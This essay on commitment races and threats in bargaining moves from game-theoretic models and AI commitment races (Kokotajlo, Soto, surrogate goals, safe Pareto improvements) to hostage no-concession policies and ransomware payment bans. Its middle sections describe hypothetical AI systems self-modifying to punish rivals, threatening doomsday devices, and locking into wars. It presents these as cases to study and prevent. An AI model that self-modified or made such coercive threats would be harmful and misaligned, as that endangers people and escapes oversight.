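Parfit notes that a threat-fulfiller need not be a slave master. Such a person might use threats only to protect himself from aggression, or he might refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't give him the largest share of the benefits. If both sides demand the largest share, neither gets anything.

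Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) formally modeled this possibility, which Schelling had described. Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to try to commit to a demand. Each learns only afterwards how much he would lose by backing down. If their demands are incompatible and both would lose too much by backing down, they get nothing. Crawford showed that this can happen in equilibrium, even though both bargainers are rational and understand the risk.

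Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen went further in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, a small chance that commitments fail can make conflict more certain. To see why, suppose two people are dividing 100 and will split it equally if neither is committed. Each can try to commit to taking everything, and an attempt succeeds 90% of the time. If only one of them ends up committed, the other gives in. One person's average payoff is then:

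| | The other doesn't try to commit | The other tries |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't try | 50 | 5 |
| He tries | 95 | 9.5 |

Each person does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. If the other's commitment holds, he gets nothing whether he resists or gives in. If it fails, he does much better by being committed. Both therefore try, and 81% of the time both commitments hold and the whole 100 is lost. They get an average of 9.5 each, when they could have had 50 each.

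If commitments never failed, a bargainer facing a committed opponent would get nothing whether or not they also committed, so even a tiny cost would be a reason not to commit. According to Ellingsen and Miettinen, either bargainer might then take everything, or conflict might be very likely.

The result depends on how much each person demands. If attempts to commit succeed 90% of the time and each person can commit only to demanding 60, someone who doesn't try gets an average of 41 against an opponent who does, while someone who tries still gets 9.5. At that success rate, trying is always better only when the demand is above 95. Trying is likewise always better for a slave on the island whose master leaves him almost nothing.

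In *Tough Negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen let commitments lapse over time. The bargainers begin with incompatible commitments and reach agreement when one commitment lapses. The agreement is more equal when commitments lapse faster. If each side's commitment has a 10% chance of lapsing each day, the first lapse comes after about five days on average, compared with about fifty days if the chance is 1%.

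These lapses can end a conflict by freeing a bargainer from his own commitment, whereas on Parfit's island a conflict can begin because one side forgets the other's commitment. Waiting for a lapse also works only if both sides survive the wait, which they wouldn't if a bomb went off.

### Committing before looking

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo generalized the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they will also give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

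An agent of this kind adapts when it learns that another has committed itself. It would often have done better to commit before it knew, so that the other had to adapt instead. Learning about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage, which gives the agent a reason to commit while it is still ignorant. Kokotajlo stresses that an agent is late if it already knows of the other's commitment when it chooses, regardless of clock time. It may learn of that commitment just by working out what the other would do.

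In his main example, two AI systems think briefly about this danger, and each modifies itself to resist and punish bullies. They define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

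A simple example, not Kokotajlo's, shows how far apart these two standards can be. Two systems are dividing 100 acres. The first gains 1 from every acre, while the second gains 1 from each acre up to 50 and nothing from any more. The Nash solution gives them 50 acres each, since 50 × 50 is the largest possible product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each system two thirds of its maximum gain, which is about 67 acres for the first and about 33 for the second. If the first system follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they ask for about 117 acres in total. Each believes that its own demand is fair and that the other is a bully.

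Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents, who might be expected to foresee this and choose better commitments, may commit before they understand enough. They have a reason to think for longer, but they also want to commit first. All of them would benefit if everyone waited, but each can gain by committing early.

Kokotajlo also thinks human experience may lead us to underestimate the danger. People rarely make devastating commitments, because they can't easily bind themselves, but an AI system might do so by changing its code. Some systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or have little reputation to lose. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks us to imagine her with the power to make any threat credible. He once resolved to follow an updateless decision theory from then on, and is now glad he couldn't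 bind himself to it.

### Would rational agents race?

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless if the other side refuses to look. In the game of chicken, a driver can throw out his steering wheel to show that he won't swerve, but he has no reason to if his opponent is wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that a driver's best choice of equipment, such as a blindfold, still depends on what he expects the other driver to do, and that they can still crash if both guess wrong.

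Yudkowsky objected that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent would get into such races. His solution, which Samin later recommended, is to refuse unfair demands at random, making them unprofitable no matter how early someone commits to them.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he was less confident about the AI systems that people will build. If experts were asked for a theory of rationality today, they would mostly offer causal or evidential decision theory, or the equilibria of standard game theory. A system might pick up such ideas early, before it is wise enough to replace them. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, was more pessimistic and said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky, who had been describing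 what a solution should look like, conceded that there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve.

Random refusal also prevents some deals when the two sides disagree about what is fair. If the second system in the land example thinks 50 acres is the fair share for each, it will accept a demand for 67 slightly less than 75% of the time, so more than a quarter of such meetings will end without a deal. That is much better than certain war, but the first system may not reduce its demand, because it sincerely considers 67 acres fair.

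Other commenters objected that the opponent may refuse to adapt, an objection Samin also faced, and that it might punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Yudkowsky said that he would refuse such an opponent, which would then gain nothing. But he would gain nothing either, so this reply shows only that his policy protects him from exploitation. The policy doesn't protect him from harm by someone who has already committed to inflicting it.

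### Why updatelessness does not remove the problem

Agents who follow updateless decision theory act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act. Martín Soto, a decision theory researcher, argued in 2024 that this doesn't remove the race to commit first. Such an agent chooses the policy that looks best given its initial beliefs. If it initially believes that others will probably yield to an aggressive policy, it chooses one and keeps to it even when it meets someone who doesn't yield, so two agents with these beliefs will fight.

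The threatener who wrote the letter thought it had a 60% chance of arriving in time. If he is free to reconsider when he sees that the target has changed, he won't make his demand. If he is updateless, his way of deciding binds him as firmly as the letter did, even though he never signed anything, so he still goes by the 60%, makes the demand and dies.

Soto describes a trade-off for an agent choosing whether to let its action depend on what it learns about others. Using this information can help it avoid needless conflict, but also lets others influence it by making commitments. If it ignores the information, it is harder to exploit but may be relying on false beliefs. The agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on what it had learned.

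Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent is never afraid of information, because it can always respond as it would have wanted to beforehand. Soto agreed, but said the agent must still decide beforehand which information should affect its actions. Agents with different initial beliefs will decide this differently, and no rule is right for all of them.

A LessWrong post from April 2025 is titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI (artificial superintelligence) can easily solve*. Soto gives a reason to doubt this. Greater intelligence makes it easier for an agent to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. If avoiding conflict is like playing against a copy, greater intelligence makes agents better at finding agreements but also better at seeking an advantage. He accepts that practical measures might still make serious conflicts rare.

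A forgetful threatener accidentally ends up in the same position as an updateless agent. He learned of the target's commitment but has forgotten it, so he acts on beliefs he held before the target made it. An updateless agent may have chosen to ignore what it learned because doing so seemed useful, but a forgetful threatener has no such reason and would want to stop if he remembered in time.

### Giving commitments a trial period

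The Boomerang protocol tries to use such second thoughts. Everyone registers commitments on a shared system, which records when each one arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed trial period, and its owner must decide before then whether to keep or withdraw it. He files this decision in a scrambled form that nobody can read yet and that he can't change later. The person whose trial period ends second may make his decision depend on the first person's, but the first person normally can't make his depend on the second's.

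In the protocol's example, Alice and Bob are playing chicken. A crash gives each of them −100. If only one swerves, the one who swerves gets −20 and the other gets 10. Alice commits to driving straight after one second, and Bob does the same a second later without having seen her commitment. In the ordinary game they would now crash. With a one-minute trial period, Bob discovers that he was second and files a decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves. An additional rule lets them find a better outcome, in which both stop and Bob pays Alice 1 and admits that she is the tougher driver. Alice then gets 11 and Bob gets −1.

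Bob could still refuse to withdraw and hope that Alice backs down. The protocol also works only if people register their commitments instead of binding themselves elsewhere. Someone could announce his final decision early and pay a trusted agent to file it, which would make the decision credible before the trial period ended.

If one driver doesn't know about the register, he can't learn from the protocol that he was second. If he knows about it but forgets to file a decision, the outcome depends on how the system treats silence. Treating silence as withdrawal is much safer, though a target who forgets to confirm his commitment to ignore threats would then lose his protection.

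A trial period for threats would help most with brief lapses of memory. The man on Parfit's island forgets only for a moment. If his threat did not bind him until the next day, he would probably remember the commitment overnight and withdraw the threat. If he forgets in 1% of periods but remembers in time in 99% of those cases, only 0.01% of periods end in an explosion. That is about the most the target can tolerate when he is protecting only coconuts. A delay helps little if the threatener's memory has faded over years, unless somebody uses the time to remind him.

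### Commitments with conditions

An agent might instead build the exception into the commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, discusses this idea in an April 2026 research agenda. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both may bind their successors before discovering that the demands add up to 120%.

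Each system could commit to demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an opponent who knows about this exception can exploit it by committing unconditionally to a large demand, since the first system will then back down. Each may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment. Gauthier gave the same reason for not letting the islander make an exception for disasters.

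An agent can also reward cooperation by committing to cooperate if and only if the other agent has committed to the same rule. An opponent that prefers mutual cooperation to none gains nothing by refusing to adopt the rule. But the agents will cooperate only if both know the rule and each can verify that the other has adopted it. An agent that verified the other's commitment years ago and has since forgotten may refuse to cooperate with a reliable partner.

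### Making conflict less harmful

The methods so far are meant to prevent incompatible commitments. A safe Pareto improvement makes the result less harmful if they happen anyway. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk favors it because agents don't have to agree on what is fair and can keep making the same demands.

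In one of its examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor system. The first demands a 50% share. The second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. If neither changes its policy, the device goes off. Suppose both add a clause under which they will fight for control without doomsday devices if negotiations fail and the other side has a similar clause. Both are then better off than if the device had gone off, and neither has lowered its demand. They could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study a related method, in which the agents play a substitute game and let its outcome settle the original one.

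According to the agenda, agents may still refuse such an offer. One may fear that the other will bargain harder once conflict is less harmful, much as an insured person may take more risks. The two may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which gives them a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) proved that, under strong assumptions, each agent prefers to take part and then ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely. One of these assumptions is that each agent can check what the other would have done in different circumstances.

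The clause has no effect if only one side knows about it, and the original strategies apply. This is no worse than before, provided that neither side has changed its demands. Suppose two agents would each have demanded 50%, with a doomsday device to punish refusal. One raises its demand to 60% because it relies on the clause to limit the damage. The other has never heard of the clause, or has forgotten to include it, and still demands 50%. They would have agreed without the clause, but now the device goes off. The agenda therefore considers requiring agents to make the same demands they would have made if they had known the other side would not take part.

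### Giving threateners something else to threaten

Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement for threats. An agent arranges to care about something that doesn't matter to its original aims, so that threateners will threaten that instead. Suppose a threatener could burn down a warehouse, which would cost him $1,000 and the owner $1,000,000. The owner hands all negotiations to an agent that is as anxious to prevent a useless tower from being built as it is to prevent the fire. Building the tower would cost the threatener $990, so he now does slightly better by threatening to build it. If he carries out the threat, he loses $990, and the owner still has his warehouse.

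The agent must be as likely to give in to a threat about the tower as to an equally credible threat about the warehouse. If it gives in less often, the threatener will go back to threatening the warehouse, and if it gives in more often, it will attract more threats. The tower must also cost nearly as much to build as the warehouse costs to burn, since a threatener who would lose little by carrying out a threat is hard to deter.

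A target who ignores threats can use a surrogate goal to protect himself when the threatener forgets the commitment. With the usual figures (a loss of 1 from complying, a harm of 1,000 and one lapse in a hundred encounters), the target loses 10 on average by ignoring threats. If the threatener still remembers the surrogate goal in 95% of lapses, the threats in those cases are against something harmless, and the target can safely refuse. His average loss then falls to 0.5, which is less than the loss from complying. Ignoring threats is better than complying only if the threatener forgets the surrogate goal in fewer than one lapse in ten.

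Counting on that would be unwise if the threatener acts out of habit. The man on Parfit's island repeats his standard threat, which dates from before the target changed. If the target had acquired a surrogate goal at the same time as his new disposition, the threatener would probably have forgotten both and threatened to use the bomb. The surrogate goal would have been more useful if the target had acquired it before the first threat, because the threatener would then have made a habit of the harmless threat.

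The Center on Long-Term Risk also thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that knows a surrogate goal will later absorb the harm may choose to be more stubborn than it otherwise would, and threateners may then refuse to cooperate. Even a sensible precaution can prevent an agent from adopting a surrogate goal in time. The agenda imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if its opponents were willing to threaten that goal instead.

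## Ransom bans and kidnappers who do not know of them

For decades, some governments have had a policy of ignoring threats. The United States and the United Kingdom say they will make no concessions to terrorists who hold their citizens hostage, in the hope that terrorists will stop taking hostages. Parfit's islander risks his own life when he refuses a threat, but a government mostly risks the life of a hostage, who may never have agreed to the policy.

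### The hostage game

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. Sandler later described their game in *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce 2003). The government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they take hostages, the government gives in or refuses.

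Let θ be the chance that the attempt fails, and p the chance that the government gives in once the terrorists have hostages. Suppose the terrorists get g if it gives in and n if it refuses, and lose L if the attempt fails. They will try to take hostages if

(1 − θ) × (p × g + (1 − p) × n) > θ × L.

If the kidnappers believe the pledge, p is 0. If they would also lose by coming away with nothing, n is negative, and they don't attempt a kidnapping. But if a refusal still brings them publicity worth 10, and a failed attempt costs them 20, they will try if the chance of failure is below one in three. The pledge doesn't deter them in that case, even though they believe it, because the publicity makes the attempt worthwhile without a ransom.

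Sandler and Arce list four conditions for the pledge to work, each of which they consider doubtful in practice. The terrorists must believe the pledge, they must gain nothing except through concessions, the government must know beforehand how much harm a refusal will do, and it must spend enough on security to make attempts fail. By the formula, the first two would be enough on their own, so security matters most when one of the others does not hold.

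The government usually can't know how much it will lose by refusing, because it doesn't know whom the terrorists will take. Suppose it loses 10 by giving in. For nine hostages out of ten, it would lose 5 by refusing, but for the tenth it would lose 50. So it keeps its pledge nine times and breaks it the tenth. If the terrorists gain 100 from a concession and lose 5 after a refusal, each successful kidnapping is worth 5.5 to them on average. If they can pick out the valuable hostage in advance, it is worth 100. The government has unintentionally made the exception for disasters that Gauthier warned about.

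Better security can partly make up for a weak pledge. If the terrorists lose 20 when an attempt fails, choosing hostages at random stops being worthwhile once about 22% of attempts fail.

Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that abandoned the pledge. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages, and in 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot. Sandler and Arce conclude that a government needs a restraint, such as a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for giving in.

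### How firm the American policy has been

The American no-concessions policy began mainly as a way to keep other governments responsible for protecting the diplomats they hosted, not as a plan to deter kidnappers. Jenkins (2018) traces its history in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, written for the research organization RAND. When guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador to Brazil in 1969, Brazil freed 15 prisoners to get him back. It freed 40 for the German ambassador in 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador after that.

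The policy hardened in March 1973, when members of Black September, a Palestinian group, took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this demand, he said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard this on the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian a few hours later. Nixon's answer became general policy, though it could not have deterred the men in Khartoum, who had already taken their hostages.

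Since then, the policy has covered only the American government's own actions. It has not stopped families and employers from paying, or other governments from making concessions for American hostages. After terrorists hijacked an American airliner to Lebanon in 1985, Israel released hundreds of prisoners whose freedom the hijackers had demanded, but denied any connection. Jenkins doubts that terrorists understand distinctions that make sense only in light of American history.

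Refusing concessions may appear to have worked when someone secretly paid. In 1971 Uruguayan guerrillas kidnapped the British ambassador, and they released him eight months later although the Uruguayan government had freed no prisoners. Opponents of concessions saw this as a victory, but in 2002 a British newspaper reported that a secret payment of £42,000 had secured his release.

Argentina's government also refused concessions, so the guerrillas there turned to companies. Their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could bring in more than $1 million, an amount that Uruguay's guerrillas had needed about thirty bank robberies to raise. The government's refusal may have protected its officials, but only by making executives more attractive targets.

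In all these cases the problem was weak or partial resolve. Publicizing the policy more would not have helped, because a kidnapper who knew exactly what had happened would have had more reason to expect a concession.

### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to measure how much giving in encourages kidnappers by estimating how terrorists' earlier successes in negotiation affected later kidnappings. In their statistical model, the number of kidnappings varies at random around an average rate, which can jump at dates estimated from the data.

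They compared the United States and the United Kingdom with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries known for making concessions, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained concessions:

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
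| Ten countries known for concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. In Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), Sandler said of this result that a government that gives in to get one person back can expect about one more to be taken.

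The differences in the table are smaller than the official policies suggest. Before 2001, kidnappers obtained concessions for Americans more often than for citizens of the ten countries, though some of these concessions probably came from other governments. Even after 2001, they succeeded in about one American case in nine. By the basic game's threshold, g / (g + k), an 89.3% chance of refusal deters only kidnappers who would gain less than about eight times what they stand to lose. The 76.2% chance in the ten countries deters those who would gain less than about three times what they stand to lose. If kidnappers knew these odds, the American policy would therefore make a difference only to those who would gain between about three and eight times what they stand to lose.

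Brandt and colleagues' result could mean that kidnappers notice who gives in, but ransoms also pay for further kidnappings, as Sandler himself points out. A group that has just received a million dollars can afford more men and vehicles, and may kidnap more people even if it knows nothing about any government's policy. The study is therefore better evidence that giving in does harm than that announcing a refusal deters kidnappers.

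### Who comes home

For *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), researchers at the think tank New America used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage abroad since 2001. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. The researchers found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

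They did find that hostages' outcomes differed widely by nationality. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom, but only 33% of the British ones and 25% of the Americans. Kidnappers murdered 90 Western hostages, of whom 41 were American and 14 British. The Islamic State (ISIS) released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages in Syria. It murdered three of the four Americans it held there, and the fourth died in captivity.

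Ransom policy may not explain the whole difference. Jenkins points out that jihadists were also at war with the United States and wanted revenge. Britain fought in the same wars, though, and New America's researchers note that French hostages were in more danger once France moved towards a harder line in 2010. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in their database came after that change. But France also began attempting more rescues, and some hostages died in these raids or in reprisal for them, so the French figures don't isolate the effect of refusing to pay.

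We can combine the two studies to ask whether refusing to pay saves hostages' lives overall. Leaving out cases with unknown outcomes, New America reports that 28% of American hostages were killed or remained in captivity, compared with 12% of all Western hostages. Suppose these are the rates under refusal and payment respectively. If a country that pays has 100 citizens kidnapped, 12 never come home. If paying had increased kidnappings by 87%, the highest of Brandt and colleagues' estimates, refusing would have cut the number kidnapped to about 53, but 28% of them, or about 15 people, would not come home.

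On these figures, refusing to pay prevents nearly half of the kidnappings, but slightly more people are lost. Refusing would lose fewer people only if paying increased kidnappings by more than 133%. For hostages of jihadists, whose release rate is 25% with refusal and 81% with payment, paying would have to increase kidnappings almost fourfold.

The calculation is rough. It overstates the harm of refusal if some of the Americans would have died whatever their government did, but understates that harm by including Americans and Britons in the 12% average. It also leaves out the attacks that terrorists pay for with ransoms. Jenkins thinks that denying terrorists this money is a reason to keep the policy even if it deters nobody, and that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnappers is stronger than the evidence that refusals deter them.

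### Why the studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues ask how many kidnappings there would have been under a different policy, while New America counts the ones that happened. Both could be right, because Americans might be the most frequent victims and still be safer than if their government had paid. As Sandler told Horner, Americans will be the leading target whatever they do, but would be an even bigger one if they gave in. New America's counts also don't adjust for how many Americans, Italians or Britons were living or travelling in dangerous places.

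A more basic disagreement is over whether kidnappers choose their victims by nationality. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study by Loertscher and Milton, which found that nationality affected what jihadists did with hostages but not whom they took. Kidnappers often seized whoever happened to be within reach. In some countries, criminal gangs took anyone they could and sold the hostages to terrorists.

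Suppose a gang can recognize Westerners but can't tell their nationalities until it has kidnapped them. One in five is American and brings no ransom, while each of the others brings $2 million. The gang expects $1.6 million from each kidnapping, instead of the $2 million it would expect if Americans paid too. The American policy therefore cuts the expected ransom for any Westerner by a fifth, which protects Germans as much as Americans. But once the gang has learned its hostages' nationalities, the policy hurts only the Americans, because no one will pay to free them.

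New America's comparison could not detect this kind of deterrence, because it protects everyone equally. A single government would also find it hard to justify refusing to pay, since most of the people it protected would be other countries' citizens. If all Western governments refused, the gang would expect no ransom from any of them, and knowing a victim's nationality would no longer matter.

This gang may know every government's ransom policy, but it doesn't know who the victim is. As on Parfit's island, the victim suffers for a commitment that did nothing to prevent the threat.

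### Not knowing, not believing and not caring

Jenkins gives three reasons why kidnappers might ignore the American policy. They might not know about it, they might not believe it, or it might not matter to them.

He has little direct evidence for the first reason. An international database lists 356 Americans whom terrorists kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. In 18 of these cases the kidnappers were remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, and Jenkins doubts that they understood the policy. They probably never knew of it, so these cases are not examples of forgetting.

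The 18 cases are about 5% of the 356 kidnappings, but f, the chance of ignorance in any one encounter, may have been different, because nobody counts the encounters in which a potential kidnapper remembered the policy and did nothing. If the policy had deterred everyone who knew about it, only people who didn't know would have committed the 356 kidnappings. Some of the kidnappers in the other cases may also have been ignorant of it, but many belonged to organized groups that followed the news closely. Disbelief or indifference better explains their kidnappings.

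Jenkins considers indifference the most important reason. Unknown kidnappers, mostly criminal gangs after money, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and they didn't care whether the money came from a government or a family. Other groups wanted publicity, demanded something from a different government, or used hostages as shields against bombing. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, a 2015 opinion piece, points out that terrorists' first demands are usually political and that money is often their fallback. ISIS made no ransom demands for its 17 hostages in Syria until many months after capturing them.

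A group that gains more from killing a hostage in public than from keeping him alive is giving a warning in Parfit's sense, so refusing to pay won't stop it. Some terrorists make demands they know a government will reject, so they can blame the government when they kill the hostage.

Jenkins finds that kidnappings fall most reliably when the police catch the kidnappers and break up their groups. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, with the help of federal agents who use the negotiations to find the kidnappers. After the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby son led to tougher laws and federal investigations, the police caught almost every kidnapper, and the crime became rare. Like a ransom ban, the risk of arrest deters only kidnappers who know about it, but arrests also stop those who didn't know from kidnapping again. Refusing to pay does not stop a group from kidnapping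 again if it kills its hostage and escapes.

### Freezing a family's money

A government that wants kidnappers to get nothing also has to stop families from paying. Italy tried this after a long series of kidnappings by criminal gangs, including 487 between 1970 and 1982. According to Jenkins, the government outlawed ransom payments, banned insurance against them and froze bank accounts in some cases. It did so partly to stop wealthy families from staging kidnappings to evade taxes and currency controls. Families who cooperated with the authorities could still negotiate. Jenkins thinks outlawing ransoms had little apparent effect in Italy or Colombia.

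In 1991, an Italian law made freezing assets a standard response to kidnapping for ransom. Prosecutors had to seek a freeze on the property of the victim, the victim's spouse and relatives living with them. These kidnappings became rare in Italy during the 1990s, but this is weak evidence that the law worked, because they had already fallen a long way in the 1980s and the police had been breaking up the gangs.

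The freeze deals with weak resolve by making it hard for a family to pay even if they are desperate to. It resembles the $5,000 bet that Schelling's house buyer made, except that the state imposes it. But the authorities can impose it only if they hear about the kidnapping. A family that expects a freeze has a reason to hide the kidnapping from the police and borrow the money from friends, and the kidnapper has the same reason to demand silence.

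If the kidnapper has never heard of the law, the freeze makes matters worse. He takes a hostage expecting to be paid, but the family can't pay. He may not believe them when they say so, since every family has a reason to claim it has no money.

Jenkins also doubts that juries would convict parents for trying to save their child. A ban changes little if nobody expects prosecutions, and even if prosecutors do enforce it, the penalty has to be very large to outweigh the danger to the hostage.

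### Attackers who don't check

Criminals now use a similar method with ransomware, scrambling a victim's files and demanding payment for the key. North Carolina and Florida have passed laws forbidding public bodies to pay. In January 2025 the British government proposed a ban for public bodies, including hospitals and local councils, and for operators of critical infrastructure. Other businesses would have to notify the authorities before paying. In July 2025 the government said it intended to go ahead.

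Such a ban is meant to make the protected organizations unattractive targets. It is most likely to work against criminals who study a victim before attacking, for example to find out how much it can afford. These criminals can see that the victim is a hospital, look up the law and choose another target.

Many attacks are less selective. A program may spread from one computer to another, and the criminals may learn whose files they have encrypted only when the victim contacts them. Suppose a tenth of the victims are forbidden to pay and comply, and 30% of the others pay. The ban reduces the share of victims who pay from 30% to 27%. The criminals might not notice, and if they did, they could not spare the protected organizations. Like the gang that can't see passports, they don't know who their victims are when they attack, and publicizing the ban more widely would not change that.

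Ransomware also differs from the basic game in its timing. The criminals do much of the harm before they make any demand, and afterwards they lose almost nothing by keeping the key. With k close to zero, the threshold g / (g + k) is close to 1, so almost any chance of payment makes the demand worthwhile. Only the cost of the attack itself can deter them. If a is the cost of attacking one more victim, r the share of victims who pay and R the average ransom, they will attack if

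r × R > a.

If the ransom is £100,000 and each attack costs £100, attacking is profitable as long as more than one victim in a thousand pays. Automation makes attacks cheaper, so fewer victims need to pay for them to remain profitable.

The penalty for paying also has to be large enough to deter payment. If a hospital would lose £10 million by refusing and the ransom is £1 million, a fine below £9 million would still leave it better off paying, unless its managers feared prison or disgrace. The government could exempt emergencies, but criminals who knew about the exemption would then have a reason to cause emergencies.

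A ban on all payments would avoid one of these problems, because criminals would not have to know who was covered. They would not even need to know the law existed, since they would see their income fall. But the fall would have to be enormous to make attacks unprofitable. If the share of victims who paid dropped from 30% to 1%, each attack would still bring in £1,000 on average, ten times what it cost.
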